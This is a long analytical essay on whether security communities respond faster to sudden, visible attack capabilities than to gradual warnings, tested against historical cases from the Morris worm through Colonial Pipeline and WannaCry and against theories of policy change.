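# How security communities respond to sudden capability advances and to gradual warnings

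## What counts as a shock, a warning and a response

The security community is the loose group of people and organizations that defend computer systems: software makers, maintainers of existing code, administrators, security firms, researchers, regulators and government agencies. Sometimes they learn of a new danger from a single event that shows everyone at once what attackers can do. More often the evidence comes in small pieces over months or years, and no one piece forces anybody to act. People have long asked whether defenders move faster after a sudden, visible advance in attackers' abilities than after gradual warnings. The question became pressing again in April 2026, when the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, became public.

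A case from 2002 shows both kinds of news. On July 30 the developers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic, announced a flaw that let an outsider take over a web server, and they published the fix the same morning. On September 13 an administrator reported a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that was breaking into servers through that flaw. The flaw and the fix were the same as in July, but now somebody was using the flaw. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed 891 servers through those weeks and found that almost 60% were still open to attack when the worm appeared.

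### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is working code or a method that uses the flaw. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, and it protects a user only once somebody has installed it.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a US center that helps people report and fix flaws, describes the usual process. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter (often the same person) tells the vendor, who makes the product. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others in the queue, then writes and tests a fix. The public learns of the flaw from an advisory, and finally the deployers, who run the software, install the fix. A coordinator may pass messages between all of these parties. CERT/CC notes that one organization often plays several of these roles; a cloud company,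 for example, can be both vendor and deployer. A handful of specialists can take a flaw from discovery to advisory, but installation requires action from everyone who runs the software.

*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports that the fix for a software flaw came before public disclosure in about 86% of the cases it examined and after it in about 6%. But attackers may also act before disclosure. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* includes a stage of private exploitation, in which the discoverer and perhaps a few associates use a flaw that nobody else knows about. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, argue that only the first three steps in a flaw's life (its creation, discovery and first disclosure) have to come in order. After that, the fix, wide publicity and what they call scripting (packaging the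 attack so that people with little or no skill can run it) can come in any order.

One of their cases concerns phf, a small directory-lookup program that came with popular web servers in the 1990s. Jennifer Myers posted details of a flaw in it on February 5, 1996, and over the next few weeks IBM, CERT/CC and an Australian response team all published instructions for fixing it. The first known attack script appeared in June. Reported break-ins did not rise much until August, six months after the fix, so a defender who looked only at the first month would have thought the flaw had been handled well. The break-ins continued until November 1998.

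### Shocks, slow warnings and focusing events

A shock is a sudden, widely seen event that shows what attackers can do, whether or not it does harm. A slow warning is a gradual build-up of evidence, over months or years, that a danger is growing, with no single event that forces a decision. A demonstration is a shock that researchers, officials or developers stage to prove that an attack is possible, without causing the damage a real one would.

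Slow warnings are usually about what scholars of crisis management call a creeping crisis. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines this as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, is foreshadowed by smaller events, draws varying amounts of attention, and gets too little action from the authorities. A slow warning is the evidence for such a danger, and many dangers develop gradually without leaving much evidence.

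For shocks, the nearest concept in the study of public policy is the focusing event. John Kingdon, a political scientist, coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, tightened it in 1997. On Birkland's definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote in full, a potential focusing event has to meet several conditions:

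- it is sudden and relatively rare;
- it does harm, or reveals that harm could come;
- the actual or possible harm falls on a definable area or "community of interest";
- policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously".

Birkland added the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will focus anyone's attention, and many disasters do not.

A worm that hits the users of one product fits this definition well enough, if those users count as a community of interest. A demonstration can also fit, since the definition includes potential harm. A private briefing to software makers about a dangerous flaw does not fit, because they learn of it before the public does. "Shock" is a broader term because a shock need not be rare or cause concentrated harm.

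Events and slow warnings are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. DeLeo and colleagues tested Birkland's conditions on COVID-19, which did not meet most of them. It was not sudden to US policymakers, it was global, and officials knew of it before the public did. Yet it dominated Congress's agenda much as an earthquake might. They conclude that warnings and events lie on a continuum, and that indicators that accumulate within weeks can have the same effect as a single event. A burst of ordinary break-ins in one month might well have that effect too.

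### A jump in ability is not a jump in notice

A "sudden advance" can mean that attackers are suddenly able to do more, or that defenders suddenly notice what attackers can do. Boin and colleagues make a similar distinction for crises in general, treating the growth of a threat and the attention people pay to it as separate variables. Either can rise suddenly without the other, and computer security has examples of every combination.

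| | Defenders suddenly take notice | Defenders do not suddenly take notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers' abilities jump** | July 1998: an anonymous poster publishes the details of a mail-server flaw, with a ready-made exploit | Attackers use flaws that the public has never heard of, for 312 days on average |
| **Attackers' abilities do not jump** | November 2021: a US agency lists 287 flaws in one day that attackers were already using | 1996 to 1998: break-ins through phf continue long after the correction |

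The mail-server case comes from Arbaugh and colleagues. The flaw was in IMAP software, which lets people read email held on a server. The software's makers had quietly announced a fix on July 10 without saying exactly what was wrong. On July 16 the anonymous message made the flaw widely known and gave attackers a working tool to exploit it. CERT/CC issued an advisory on July 20.

The figure of 312 days comes from a study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, which *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarizes. Using data from 11 million computers, Bilge and Dumitraş identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The shortest campaign lasted 19 days and the longest 30 months. During that time, the attackers had a new ability that the public didn't know about. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.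 So an announcement can alert defenders while also showing other attackers where to look.

The 287 flaws are the reverse case. They were the first day's entries in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Attackers' abilities did not change that day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response center, warn that such dates show when a flaw was listed, and that the attacks began earlier, often by years. Of the 3,756 flaws for which they could find a date of exploitation, 2,401 had the date on which a catalog listed the flaw, and only 875 had a first-hand observation by a sensor. A sudden rise in a plot of these dates may therefore reflect when entries were added rather than when attacks happened.

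### Four measures of a response

"The community responded quickly" can mean at least four things.

Attention is the easiest to count. DeLeo and colleagues measured it by tallying mentions of disease outbreaks in the *New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members say on the floor of the US Congress. Formal decisions are rules, laws, orders and budgets. Work done means patches that vendors have written and, separately, patches that users have installed. Security gained is the goal of the other three, and means fewer systems that an attacker can break into, or less damage when one does.

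A fast score on one measure is weak evidence of a fast score on the next, mainly because different people are responsible for each and they face different burdens. A journalist can cover a flaw within hours. A legislature can pass a law that allocates money without changing what anybody does about the underlying danger. For example, the eleven laws that Congress passed on COVID-19 between March 2020 and that autumn paid for relief, testing and care but did not try to prevent another pandemic, according to DeLeo and colleagues. They also caution that a new law after a disaster is not evidence that anyone has learned from it. Attention does not always lead to a law, either. School shootings in the United States regularly dominate the political agenda but do not often change policy.

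The gap between writing a patch and installing it is just as wide. The press covered the OpenSSL announcement almost immediately and the major open-source vendors released updates within two days, but after a week administrators had fixed only 23% of the servers in Rescorla's sample. Some of that delay is laziness, but Arbaugh and colleagues note that careful organizations also take time to test a patch before they install it, in case it breaks something else.

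Studies of this gap usually report a "time to patch", which can run to installation from either the release of the patch or the moment a scan detects the flaw on a machine. Some researchers instead use the term for the time a vendor takes to write the fix after hearing of the problem. Figures with different starting points cannot be ranked together. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy write that "a fix's availability says nothing about its deployment", and the installation date is the hardest to get because each organization has its own and rarely makes it public.

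A computer may remain vulnerable even after its owner installs a patch. *The Attack of the Clones*, which examined how 8.4 million computers received fixes for 1,593 flaws in ten common Windows programs, describes computers that hold the same faulty code in more than one place. The owner updates one copy and typically believes the problem is solved, but the other copy leaves the computer vulnerable. The update counts as a response if we measure the work done, but it adds little security.

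Security gained is the measure with the worst data. Counts of break-ins depend on victims reporting them, and most organizations would rather not. Arbaugh and colleagues add that attackers get bored with an old flaw and administrators get tired of reporting break-ins that use it, so the count can drop while the flaw is still there. Many claims about fast responses therefore rest on attention and formal decisions, which leave a public record.

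### Two traps in comparing cases

Famous shocks are poor evidence of how much shocks matter, because people forget the ones that changed nothing. A list drawn from memory will consist mostly of shocks that led to change, so shocks will look powerful even if most of them change little.

Research on natural disasters shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Many scholars have held that floods, storms and earthquakes push governments into reform, but they relied largely on studies of one or a few cases, and those studies disagreed. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered 85 countries, including those where little had happened. It compared the disasters each country suffered in 2007–2011 with the change in its disaster policies by 2011–2015, as measured by the government's own scores on 22 activities. Countries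 with more frequent or more severe disasters did not improve more than the others, and if anything improved slightly less.

About three quarters of the countries reported better policies over the period, whether or not they had unusual disasters. A researcher who looked for reform in a badly flooded country would therefore probably have found some, and might well have credited the flood. Governments graded themselves, however, and findings about floods may not apply to computer worms. Some disasters may also have led to changes even though the study found no average effect, since countries with similar losses responded quite differently. Even so, the study gives a strong reason to distrust a list of dramatic examples as evidence that disasters cause reform.

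A shock also usually comes after years of warnings, which makes its separate effect hard to isolate. Boin and colleagues describe the murder of the Dutch lawyer Derk Wiersum in September 2019. Experts had warned for years about the growing power of organized crime in the Netherlands, but politicians had not made it a priority. The day after the murder, politicians called for a broad campaign against it. It is unclear whether the murder alone prompted this or the murder combined with a decade of expert reports. Similarly, the US House of Representatives adopted remote hearings in 2020, within months of the pandemic's arrival, but a commission had recommended arrangements for remote business after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and reformers had kept raising the idea. The pandemic made it urgent to act on a plan that already existed because of the earlier warnings. DeLeo and colleagues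 also cite research in which single events seldom opened the way to new policy, while accumulated experience did.

Computer security has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An administrator who patched OpenSSL the day after the worm appeared had already had the original advisory for six weeks, so either could have prompted the patch. Separating their effects would require one group that received only the warning and a comparable group that received only the shock, and real attacks almost never produce such groups.

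### Four views

Some think it takes a shock to prompt action on security, and that warnings alone are mostly ignored. Others agree that shocks produce action but think it is brief or aimed at the wrong thing. A third view is that slow warnings work well if they come with a deadline. A fourth is that many apparent jumps in attackers' abilities are steady trends that defenders noticed late.

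## The view that shocks move security when warnings do not

Security costs money and gets in the way of daily work, and after a year without an attack it seems to have achieved nothing. The National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002), a review of a decade of the council's reports, adds that there is no accepted way to measure security, so managers can't tell how much security a given sum will buy. Most people in that position use as little as they think they can get away with.

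A warning barely changes this calculation. A manager who hears that an attack will probably come some day has also just gone another year without one. A successful attack changes the calculation at once, because the loss is now real and customers, directors or voters want to know who let it happen. *War in Cyberspace*, a 1998 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that several decision makers at American companies told a government commission that "there has not yet been a cause for concern sufficient to demand ..." which suggests that they needed a shock before they would act.

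### A warning from 1991

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) should have changed security practice if warnings alone could. It warned that the United States had so far been lucky to avoid a successful, systematic attempt to subvert its critical computers, and that this luck would probably soon run out. It also said that the industry was not using good techniques that already existed.

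According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Fears ‘Major Computer Disaster’*, the committee also proposed a new Information Security Foundation, funded by members' subscriptions and product evaluation fees, because no existing body was in a position to do the job. It thought the market would improve security too slowly to keep up with the threats. But its warning included no deadline for action.

Eleven years later, the council's 2002 review concluded that "not much has changed with respect to security as it is practiced." The country's ability and willingness to respond had worsened relative to the threat. The council had an interest in finding its old advice still relevant, but it's hard to read this as a success for warnings. The council decided to reread its reports only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so its review of the neglected warnings was also a response to a shock.

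The 1991 committee had noticed the same pattern. It wrote that attention to computer security outside government was "episodic and fragmented" and grew in spurts after publicized attacks.

### Policy windows

Two theories from political science explain why policy might move in spurts. One is from John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event." Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe his account as three separate streams of activity:

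- Problems compete for attention, which lurches from one to the next.
- Specialists work on solutions, often for years, cutting costs and dropping whatever their colleagues won't accept. Kingdon called this "softening."
- Politics determines whether the people in power have the motive and the opportunity to act, for example after an election.

Major change needs all three at once, during a short "window of opportunity," and most windows close before anyone uses them. Those Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs wait near government with a favorite solution, looking for a problem to attach it to.

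For security, this predicts that a shock will produce a lot of talk but little change if no workable remedy exists yet, because attention will move on before anybody can design one. It also predicts that when policy does change, its content will have been developed before the shock. Kingdon also thought that a major event holds attention only if it confirms a problem "already in the back of people's minds," and warnings are mostly what put problems there. On his account, warnings matter a good deal, but they have their effect before the shock and people give them little credit for it.

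The theory is easy to misuse. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report that critics find many applications of it loose, and they quote a 2016 review which found that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. If the only evidence that a window opened is that policy changed, the theory can never be proved wrong. A fairer test is to compare the date the remedy first existed with the date of the shock.

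### Long stability, then bursts

The other theory is Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium. Policymakers can think about only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, who change policy little from year to year. Occasionally an issue draws wider attention, and then policy can change a great deal at once.

The evidence is largely statistical. If governments adjusted smoothly to a stream of unrelated news, yearly budget changes would roughly follow a bell curve. In practice, far more changes are very small, and far more are very large, than a bell curve would predict. Jones and Baumgartner, in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, attribute most of this pattern to institutional friction. The votes, procedures and vetoes between a public concern and a decision hold back change until the pressure is great enough to overcome them. A second mechanism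 is the cascade, in which politicians and journalists pick up an issue because others have. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, tested both explanations using Belgian media coverage and parliamentary questions from the 1990s and found that each mechanism contributed independently.

Applied to security, this account predicts long periods in which advice accumulates and little changes, followed by a large change. The size of that change should depend on the accumulated pressure as well as the event, so a tenth attack may prompt a response that nine similar attacks did not. Formal decisions should also change in larger and less frequent jumps than news coverage, because it is harder to pass a law than to publish a story. Unlike Kingdon's account, this one does not require a solution to have been worked out beforehand.

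### The Morris worm, November 1988

The weaknesses behind the first major internet worm were already familiar. *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a blog post from Purdue University's CERIAS research center, recalls that a 1975 paper had set out the principles of checking every access and giving each program only the privileges it needs. A study done before the worm found that up to 30% of the passwords in more than 100 password files could be guessed from the account name and a couple of variations. Congress had some awareness too. The main official account, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), was written by Congress's auditors, the GAO, in response to a request a House subcommittee chairman made on October 14, 1988, nineteen days before the worm.

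On the evening of November 2, 1988, a program by a Cornell graduate student began copying itself across the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. By morning it had infected thousands and slowed them badly, though it destroyed no files. The usual figure of 6,000 is a projection from MIT's estimate for its own machines. A Harvard researcher who asked around put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. Nobody knew whom to tell. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*.

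Programmers at Berkeley posted patches for both software flaws within two days, and most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, who had led the response at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, then wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team." According to Claims Journal (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University on November 14, twelve days after the worm appeared, and they agreed to start the team there. DARPA announced it on December 6 as the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, which later became the CERT Coordination Center.

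It began as five people in an office, with over 100 specialists on call. By the time *Communications of the ACM* described it, it had 250 staff and a $70 million budget, and there were about 300 such teams around the world.

Patching went less well. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the two flaws. In November and December, intruders got into Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation through a different flaw, for which Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. Mitre had patched many of its computers but missed the one that the intruders found. Livermore had patched its Berkeley systems and was waiting for another vendor to fix the rest.

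CERT could only make recommendations, so it couldn't have forced anyone to do better. GAO wanted an interagency group to set security policy for the whole internet. CERIAS says it took further worms to persuade the field that security involved more than cryptography and proving programs correct.

The team does not fit Kingdon's account easily, because Scherlis and Squires seem to have thought of it after fighting the worm, with no earlier plan to draw on. But a small office with a phone list needs no new law and little money, and it takes about a week to design. A more ambitious remedy might well have come after the policy window closed.

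### Code Red and Nimda, 2001

Two outbreaks spread by email among Microsoft's customers, Melissa in 1999 and ILOVEYOU in 2000. On June 18, 2001, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in its web server software. About a month later, the Code Red worm began spreading through that flaw. Nimda followed on September 18, spreading by several routes at once, including email and web servers.

Jason Healey led an investment bank's response to these worms. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), he recalls that the bank should have had ample defenses, with good governance, a strong security team and a vulnerability management program, but that "none of that mattered" because all the worms exploited Microsoft's insecure software. Only Microsoft could reduce the number of flaws its customers had to patch.

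On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo, "Trustworthy Computing," telling them to fix security problems rather than add features whenever they had to choose. The memo came 119 days after Nimda and about six months after Code Red. According to the legal scholar Scott Shapiro, whom Healey quotes, 8,500 employees then stopped developing features for Windows, and security engineers spent the next two months retraining staff to design secure software. It is hard to think of a report that has stopped work on a company's main product for two months.

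Healey believes these changes made computers in general less vulnerable. If so, the benefit took time, since SQL Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all struck after the memo. He also credits the growing security industry, and nobody has separated the two effects.

It is less clear that a shock moved Microsoft. Healey says companies and policymakers pushed it to change, and by January 2002 they had been through at least four major outbreaks in three years. Microsoft had also started a smaller program, the Secure Windows Initiative, before Code Red appeared. Shocks that come every few months start to resemble a gradual warning, and punctuated equilibrium fits that pattern better than one decisive event does.

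### Heartbleed, April 2014

Heartbleed was another flaw in OpenSSL. The 2002 worm had not led to adequate funding for the project. When Heartbleed was disclosed in 2014, OpenSSL had roughly one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although a large share of the web's encrypted traffic depended on it.

On April 7, 2014, the OpenSSL project disclosed that anybody could read pieces of a vulnerable server's memory, which might contain passwords or the server's secret keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years. Seventeen days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen large technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to support neglected projects. By the end of May, the fund had agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL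 developers.

Kingdon's account fits this case well. The remedy was mostly money, and the foundation already had a model for spending it, because it paid Linus Torvalds to work on Linux full time. The contrast with 2002 is harder to explain, because the companies set up the fund before anybody knew how much harm Heartbleed had done. By 2014, some of the richest companies in the world relied on OpenSSL and found their dependence embarrassing, which may explain the difference. The amount of damage does not predict the response very well.

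### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, 2020–2021

Two sets of warnings preceded the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security in the United States, had relied on voluntary guidelines for about a decade, and in 2018 government auditors found weaknesses in how it ran the program. Federal agencies had also neglected advice to use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and encryption. Both had been best practice in industry for decades but had "failed to break through the internal bureaucracy," according to the trade publication SC Magazine.

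In December 2020, investigators revealed that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds and used it to break into the networks of several US federal agencies. On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, shut down its pipeline after criminals locked its business computers and demanded a ransom. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and gas stations ran out of fuel.

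President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity on May 12, five days after the shutdown. On May 27, the TSA issued its first binding cybersecurity directive for pipelines, which required operators to report incidents within twelve hours and to name a coordinator reachable at any time. A second directive, on July 20, required specific protections against attack.

Suzanne Spaulding, who had led the agency that became CISA, told SC Magazine that political will "comes about as a result of incidents." She said members of Congress expected questions about the Colonial Pipeline at town hall meetings and "suddenly got religion." SolarWinds was arguably the more serious breach of national security, but unlike the pipeline shutdown, it had not disrupted gasoline supplies.

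The order also raises the main objection to this view. It was signed five days after Colonial shut down, but White House officials had been preparing it since SolarWinds and had spoken publicly about it months before the shutdown. Its rules reflect that history, since they covered federal agencies and the companies that sell them software, not pipelines. The shutdown may have determined when the order was signed while contributing almost nothing to its text.

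Defenders of the view reply that without the shock the draft might have stayed a draft, as many do. OODA Loop's *From Solar Sunrise to Solar Winds* (2021) lists recommendations that recurred in US national plans and reports in 2000, 2003, 2006 and twice in 2008, including better information sharing, more training and central coordination. It counts eleven years of the same advice. Some of the items, such as "better policies", are so vague that any government could repeat them indefinitely, so the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Multifactor authentication is a better example, because it is specific, officials had known about it for years, and agencies still had not adopted it everywhere.

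I find the reply unconvincing for the executive order and much stronger for the pipeline directives. A new administration had already committed to the order, so without the Colonial attack it would probably have come out some weeks later. The order was still a response to an earlier shock, since SolarWinds had prompted the draft. For pipelines, a decade of voluntary guidelines and a critical audit had not produced a binding cybersecurity rule, but the TSA issued one within three weeks of the Colonial attack. Some of what it required was familiar advice, but the legal duty to follow it was new.

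### Old remedies and new dates

The same comparison can be made for all four cases.

| Event | Main decision | Time from event | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Agreement to found CERT | 12 days | No known plan for such a team |
| Code Red and Nimda | Trustworthy Computing memo | About 6 months; 119 days | A smaller security program at Microsoft |
| Heartbleed | Core Infrastructure Initiative | 17 days | A model for paying open-source developers |
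| Colonial Pipeline | Executive order | 5 days | A draft prompted by SolarWinds |
| Colonial Pipeline | First pipeline directive | 20 days | Voluntary guidelines |

In most rows, somebody had already worked out at least part of the remedy before the shock, as Kingdon would expect. The speed of a response therefore partly reflects how much work people had done beforehand. Anyone who looked only at the five days between Colonial's shutdown and the president's signature would greatly overestimate what a shock can do by itself. Shocks still matter because a rule that arrives five years sooner protects people for five more years, and turning voluntary advice into a legal duty changes what the advice can achieve, even if the wording stays the same.

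These four cases also leave out attacks that changed little. SC Magazine describes the attacks of 2020 and 2021 as the final straw after years of similar incidents, which industry and government had mostly met with indifference or lip service. In 2014 hackers devastated Sony Pictures, and in 2015 the government disclosed the theft of millions of people's personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management. Both attacks got leaders' attention, yet in 2021 officials were still struggling to get basic protections into federal agencies. Anyone who thinks shocks move security has to explain why these two attacks led to so much less change than the one on Colonial. The lines at gas stations are a plausible explanation, but explanations like this are easy to find after the fact.

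Broader studies of cybersecurity policy find more continuity than the famous cases suggest. Sivan-Sevilla (2019), in *Explaining Policy Change in Governing Digital Technology Risks*, analyzed 30 US federal cybersecurity policies by coding 463 key sentences. The policies date from 1996 to 2018, a period that includes Code Red, Nimda, Heartbleed and the Sony attack. Policymakers described the danger in alarming terms, but the policies they adopted were only loosely connected to that alarm and relied on decision-making structures from early in the period. The study compared policies with the language used to justify them, so it did not directly test the effect of attacks. Still, if shocks regularly remade policy, it should have found less stagnation.

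Shively (2021), in *Cybersecurity policy and the Trump administration*, found something similar over a shorter period. The administration moved from a nominally defensive posture to a nominally offensive one, but existing ideas and commitments still constrained its policy. That fits the long periods of little change in Baumgartner and Jones's theory. It also suggests that when a shock does change policy, the government will usually use an arrangement it already has.

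## The view that shocks bring brief or misdirected action

The attacks on Sony Pictures and the Office of Personnel Management got leaders' attention but changed little. Some people think shocks usually have this result. They make three claims, any of which could be true without the others: attention fades before anyone finishes the work, defenders prepare for the last attack and neglect the next one, and people who gain from alarm exaggerate the danger.

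### SQL Slammer

The Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001 gave anyone running Microsoft's server software good reason to install its patches promptly. But in January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm spread through SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, using a flaw the company had patched six months earlier. Seltzer (2003) reports in *Patches?*, a column for the trade publication eWeek, that Slammer reached most of its victims within ten minutes, so anyone who hadn't already patched had no time to react. Thousands of servers still lacked the patch, including some at Microsoft, a year after Bill Gates's memo had told the company to put security first.

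Seltzer blamed the administrators. Microsoft hadn't written an installer for the patch, but applying it meant changing one file and restarting the server, and several mailing lists had announced it. Some people said they had been too busy, which he compared to being too busy to brush your teeth.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, was more sympathetic after a later outbreak. The Zotob worm appeared on August 14, 2005, less than five days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. In *The Zotob Worm*, Schneier points out that this patch was one of six Microsoft released that day, three of them rated critical. Large companies have to test patches, so they can't install everything at once. Nobody knew which of the six mattered most until that weekend.

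If Schneier is right, administrators who wait for an attack are partly using it to decide which patches to install. Although that is a reasonable way to save effort when a worm takes weeks to spread, it is a terrible one when the worm takes ten minutes. It also doesn't justify a six-month delay, and Schneier wrote that worms using flaws that old still found "huge swaths of the Internet unpatched."

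This evidence doesn't prove that attention had faded. Proving that would require data on how quickly the same organizations patched before Code Red, just after it and a year later. Some of Slammer's victims may never have paid much attention to Code Red, which attacked web servers, not databases.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two outbreaks in 2017 make a better test, because they used the same flaw and came less than seven weeks apart. In March, Microsoft patched the flaw, which was in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for it that apparently came from the US National Security Agency. On May 12, the WannaCry worm began using that exploit to lock files and demand a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The patch was free, and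 Microsoft now extended it to versions of Windows it no longer supported.

NotPetya used the same flaw 46 days later, on June 27. It got into companies in Ukraine through a tampered update to their accounting software, then spread through the networks of multinationals such as the shipping company Maersk. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

An organization could have learned from WannaCry and still fallen victim to NotPetya. Besides exploiting unpatched computers, NotPetya could steal passwords from an infected computer and use them to log in to others, including fully patched ones. One overlooked computer could therefore be enough to bring down a network whose owner had patched nearly everything. The 46 days between the attacks were also a short time for attention to fade. More likely, many organizations were still patching when NotPetya arrived, and some had taken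 WannaCry as a reason to install one patch when they also needed to limit what a stolen password could do.

### How long attention lasts

The most direct figures on fading attention come from ManageEngine (2026), a division of Zoho that sells IT management software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In July 2026 it surveyed 700 IT and cybersecurity leaders, 500 in the United States and 200 in Canada, all of whom had been through a security incident or breach. Half worked at mid-sized organizations and half at large ones.

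The survey asked how long the extra attention to security lasted afterwards:

| Duration of increased attention | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under a month | 4% |
| 1–3 months | 40% |
| 4–6 months | 40% |
| Over half a year, but not permanently | 8% |
| Permanently | 8% |

Respondents most often blamed competing business priorities, tight budgets and fatigue for the lack of lasting improvement. Eighteen percent said that repeated incidents had reduced their urgency because incidents now felt unavoidable.

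These numbers deserve some suspicion because they are people's recollections, there is no comparison group of organizations that escaped a breach, and a company that sells security tools benefits if customers believe they are neglecting security. The survey also included a question about what the organizations had changed. In response, 44% reported no structural or strategic change, 30% reported targeted improvements, and 26% reported broader, long-term ones. So more than half say they made lasting improvements, even though the heightened attention usually ended within six months.

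In *Cybersecurity attention fades within months after a breach*, Markovic (2026) reports that organizations typically began by patching, reviewing who has access to what, and improving backups. Six months of attention is long enough to set up a backup system, which then needs only modest upkeep, but it's much too short for patching, because new flaws keep appearing and somebody has to deal with them every month.

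### Lithuania and the missing election

Governments usually need more than six months to change policy, so fading attention should hurt them more. In *Gradually and then suddenly*, Vilpišauskas (2024) studied how Lithuania responded to a growing number of cyberattacks attributed to Russia. The country took about a decade to build adequate laws and institutions. Policymakers didn't understand the subject well and gave it little attention or money, and the bodies sharing responsibility for it coordinated poorly.

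After Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014, Lithuanian policymakers began to see cybersecurity as a matter of national security. But major reform came only in 2017 and 2018, after a parliamentary election created what Vilpišauskas calls a window of opportunity. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much larger shock, but it brought only operational changes and left the policy largely unchanged.

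A shock without a political opening may change how people see a problem without changing the law. The shock of 2014 had its main effect about three years later, when a new parliament could act on it. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that the effects of shocks fade, because the new view of cybersecurity evidently lasted until then. It also fits Kingdon's theory, since in 2022 Lithuania had a serious problem but its next parliamentary election was two years away.

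The response in 2022 may instead have been small because the reforms of 2017 and 2018 had already given the government most of what it needed, in which case a small response was appropriate. We can't tell from one country's history which explanation is correct, but this history does show that the size of a shock is a poor guide to the size of the reform. The decisive shock was not a cyberattack on Lithuania, though the country had already suffered many.

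### Preparing for the wrong attack

Code Red entered through web servers, Slammer through databases and WannaCry through file sharing, so defenders who closed only the last worm's entry point would have been no safer from the next one. NotPetya suggests that defenders sometimes fail to do even that much, because its victims included organizations that had not finished preparing for the previous attack.

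Governments have made a similar mistake about who the attackers would be. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) describes how the main suspect in American debates kept changing. In the 1980s it was foreign spies. In the 1990s experts began to worry about terrorists, and at the start of the Bush administration about hostile states. After September 11, 2001, terrorists became the main suspects again. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Saddam Hussein's government appeared on the list of states able to wage cyberwar. People had transferred the latest shock to a different field, since the September 11 hijackers used planes and their attack gave almost no evidence of what terrorists could do with computers.

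Lawson also gives an older example. The US Navy had long wanted amateur radio operators off the frequencies it used, and it got its way in 1912, after reports that amateurs might have hampered the rescue of the *Titanic*'s survivors. The shock helped the side that already had a proposal, and that proposal had little to do with why the ship sank.

American officials also spent years preparing for a "cyber Pearl Harbor," a surprise attack through computers that would cause catastrophic physical damage, though none had ever happened. The study *Cyber Pearl Harbor* traces the phrase from 1991 to 2016 and finds that its meaning stayed largely the same. Russia then interfered in the 2016 presidential election with stolen emails and social media campaigns. Many critics have since argued that the fixation on Pearl Harbor left the United States preparing for the wrong threat.

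The critics have the benefit of hindsight. If the government had concentrated on elections, they could have made the same criticism after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in 2021. Pipelines were the sort of infrastructure that the Pearl Harbor scenarios were about, although the attackers were a criminal gang and the fuel came back within days. The scenarios were wrong about the scale of the damage and often about the culprit, but protecting infrastructure was not a waste of effort.

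### Who gains from alarm

Lawson uses "cyber-doom scenarios" to mean hypothetical stories in which a cyberattack wrecks essential services, causing the economy or society itself to collapse. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler said that attackers in Libya, Tehran or Pyongyang could shut down the entire American banking system. In a 2010 book, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagined an attack that crippled all US infrastructure in fifteen minutes and killed thousands of people.

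In 2007, cyberattacks attributed to Russia disrupted websites in Estonia, and the speaker of the Estonian parliament compared the attacks to a nuclear explosion. A scientist at the NATO cyber defense center in Tallinn later judged their immediate effects "minimal" or "nonexistent."

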